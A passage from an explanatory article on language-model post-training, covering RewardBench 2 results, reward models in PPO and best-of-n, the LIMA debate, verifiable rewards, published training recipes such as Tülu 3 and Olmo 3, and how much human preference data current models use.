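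*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Other prompts have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the difference in score between right and wrong answers should be larger than the difference between two right answers, such as "red" and "green".

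Accuracy on the test was a good guide to how well a reward model worked in best-of-16 sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The PPO experiments trained the same starting model with each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and a DPO model trained on comparable data averaged 60.3. Well-matched reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought PPO to about the DPO model's level. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they descended from a different model than the policy did. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt performance.

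The likely reason is the drift that causes overoptimization, since PPO changes the policy during training and best-of-n doesn't. Ivison and colleagues' experiments with larger reward models fit this explanation. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the best-of-16 gain from 5.8 to 10.3 points but raised the PPO average by only 0.6, mostly because of better results in mathematics. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top-scoring one.

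### Is preference training needed at all?

*Bridging the Gap* also raised the question of whether a small set of excellent examples could replace feedback. The question referred to LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that researchers at Meta and elsewhere fine-tuned in 2023 on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without preference training. People judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and at least as good as those of OpenAI's feedback-trained text-davinci-003 on 65%. The LIMA team argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use.

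Preference training seems to teach little new knowledge. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the best datasets raised instruction following and truthfulness by more than 8 points, while scores for factual knowledge barely changed. But LIMA doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary, because GPT-4 still won most of the comparisons, and many of LIMA's examples were forum answers that readers had upvoted, so human preferences had already helped select them.

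Later work also found limits to what a few examples can teach. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx reported in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance in mathematics, coding and instruction following kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples. A handful of examples changed a model's style in mathematics but did not bring it to its best accuracy. Developers have accordingly used far more examples. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used more than 900,000 in supervised fine-tuning alone.

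### Verifiable rewards and newer recipes

A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues scored a response 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise, using a program that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. They left out proofs, which answer matching can't check, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests. A short program can check precise instructions, such as Lambert's example of starting every sentence of a poem with "g".

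The place of these checks in training has grown quickly:

- **Llama 3 (2024)** went through six rounds of training. Human annotators compared responses from recent models, a reward model selected good responses for fine-tuning, and DPO followed. Meta found that DPO needed less computation than PPO at this scale.
- **Tülu 3 (2024)** used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4o, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics and precise instructions.
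- **DeepSeek-R1 (2025)** made verifiable rewards the main source of its reasoning ability. An experimental version trained with no supervised fine-tuning at all rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.
- **Olmo 3 (2025)**, also from the Allen Institute, kept the three stages of Tülu 3. For many of its DPO pairs, the developers simply took a large model's answer as the chosen one and a much smaller model's as the rejected one.

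The Olmo 3 pairs are an exception to the evidence for on-policy data, since other models wrote both responses and nobody judged them. They seem to work as preparation for the reinforcement learning that follows.

The 2026 recipes behind Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use distillation to merge several specialist models into one final model, which learns to imitate them. Distillation can also use fresh responses. In on-policy distillation, the final model writes an answer and a specialist computes its own probability for each token. Comparing the two models' probabilities gives a separate signal for every token, as in the self-distillation from users' messages described earlier, so training can identify a wrong step in a long answer.

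Verifiable rewards now drive much of the progress in mathematics, programming and following exact instructions. Developers still need preferences or rubrics to judge whether advice is tactful or a story is moving. The two kinds of reward can work together. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on both mathematics problems with checked answers and ordinary requests scored by a reward model. It did better on ordinary requests than a model trained only on those.

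### How much human preference data do current models use?

Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Published recipes such as those of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 show that a capable model can get most of its preference pairs from other models. Human comparisons are expensive, so new teams often skip them and use AI feedback or an existing reward model. Developers still pay people, but Lambert says much of their work is now writing prompts and difficult tasks.

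Even a published percentage of judgements made by people could mislead. Suppose people make 10,000 comparisons, and a reward model trained on them scores two million responses. People would have made about 0.5% of the judgements, but every score would depend on their comparisons. A useful disclosure would include the number of human judgements and what each set was used for.
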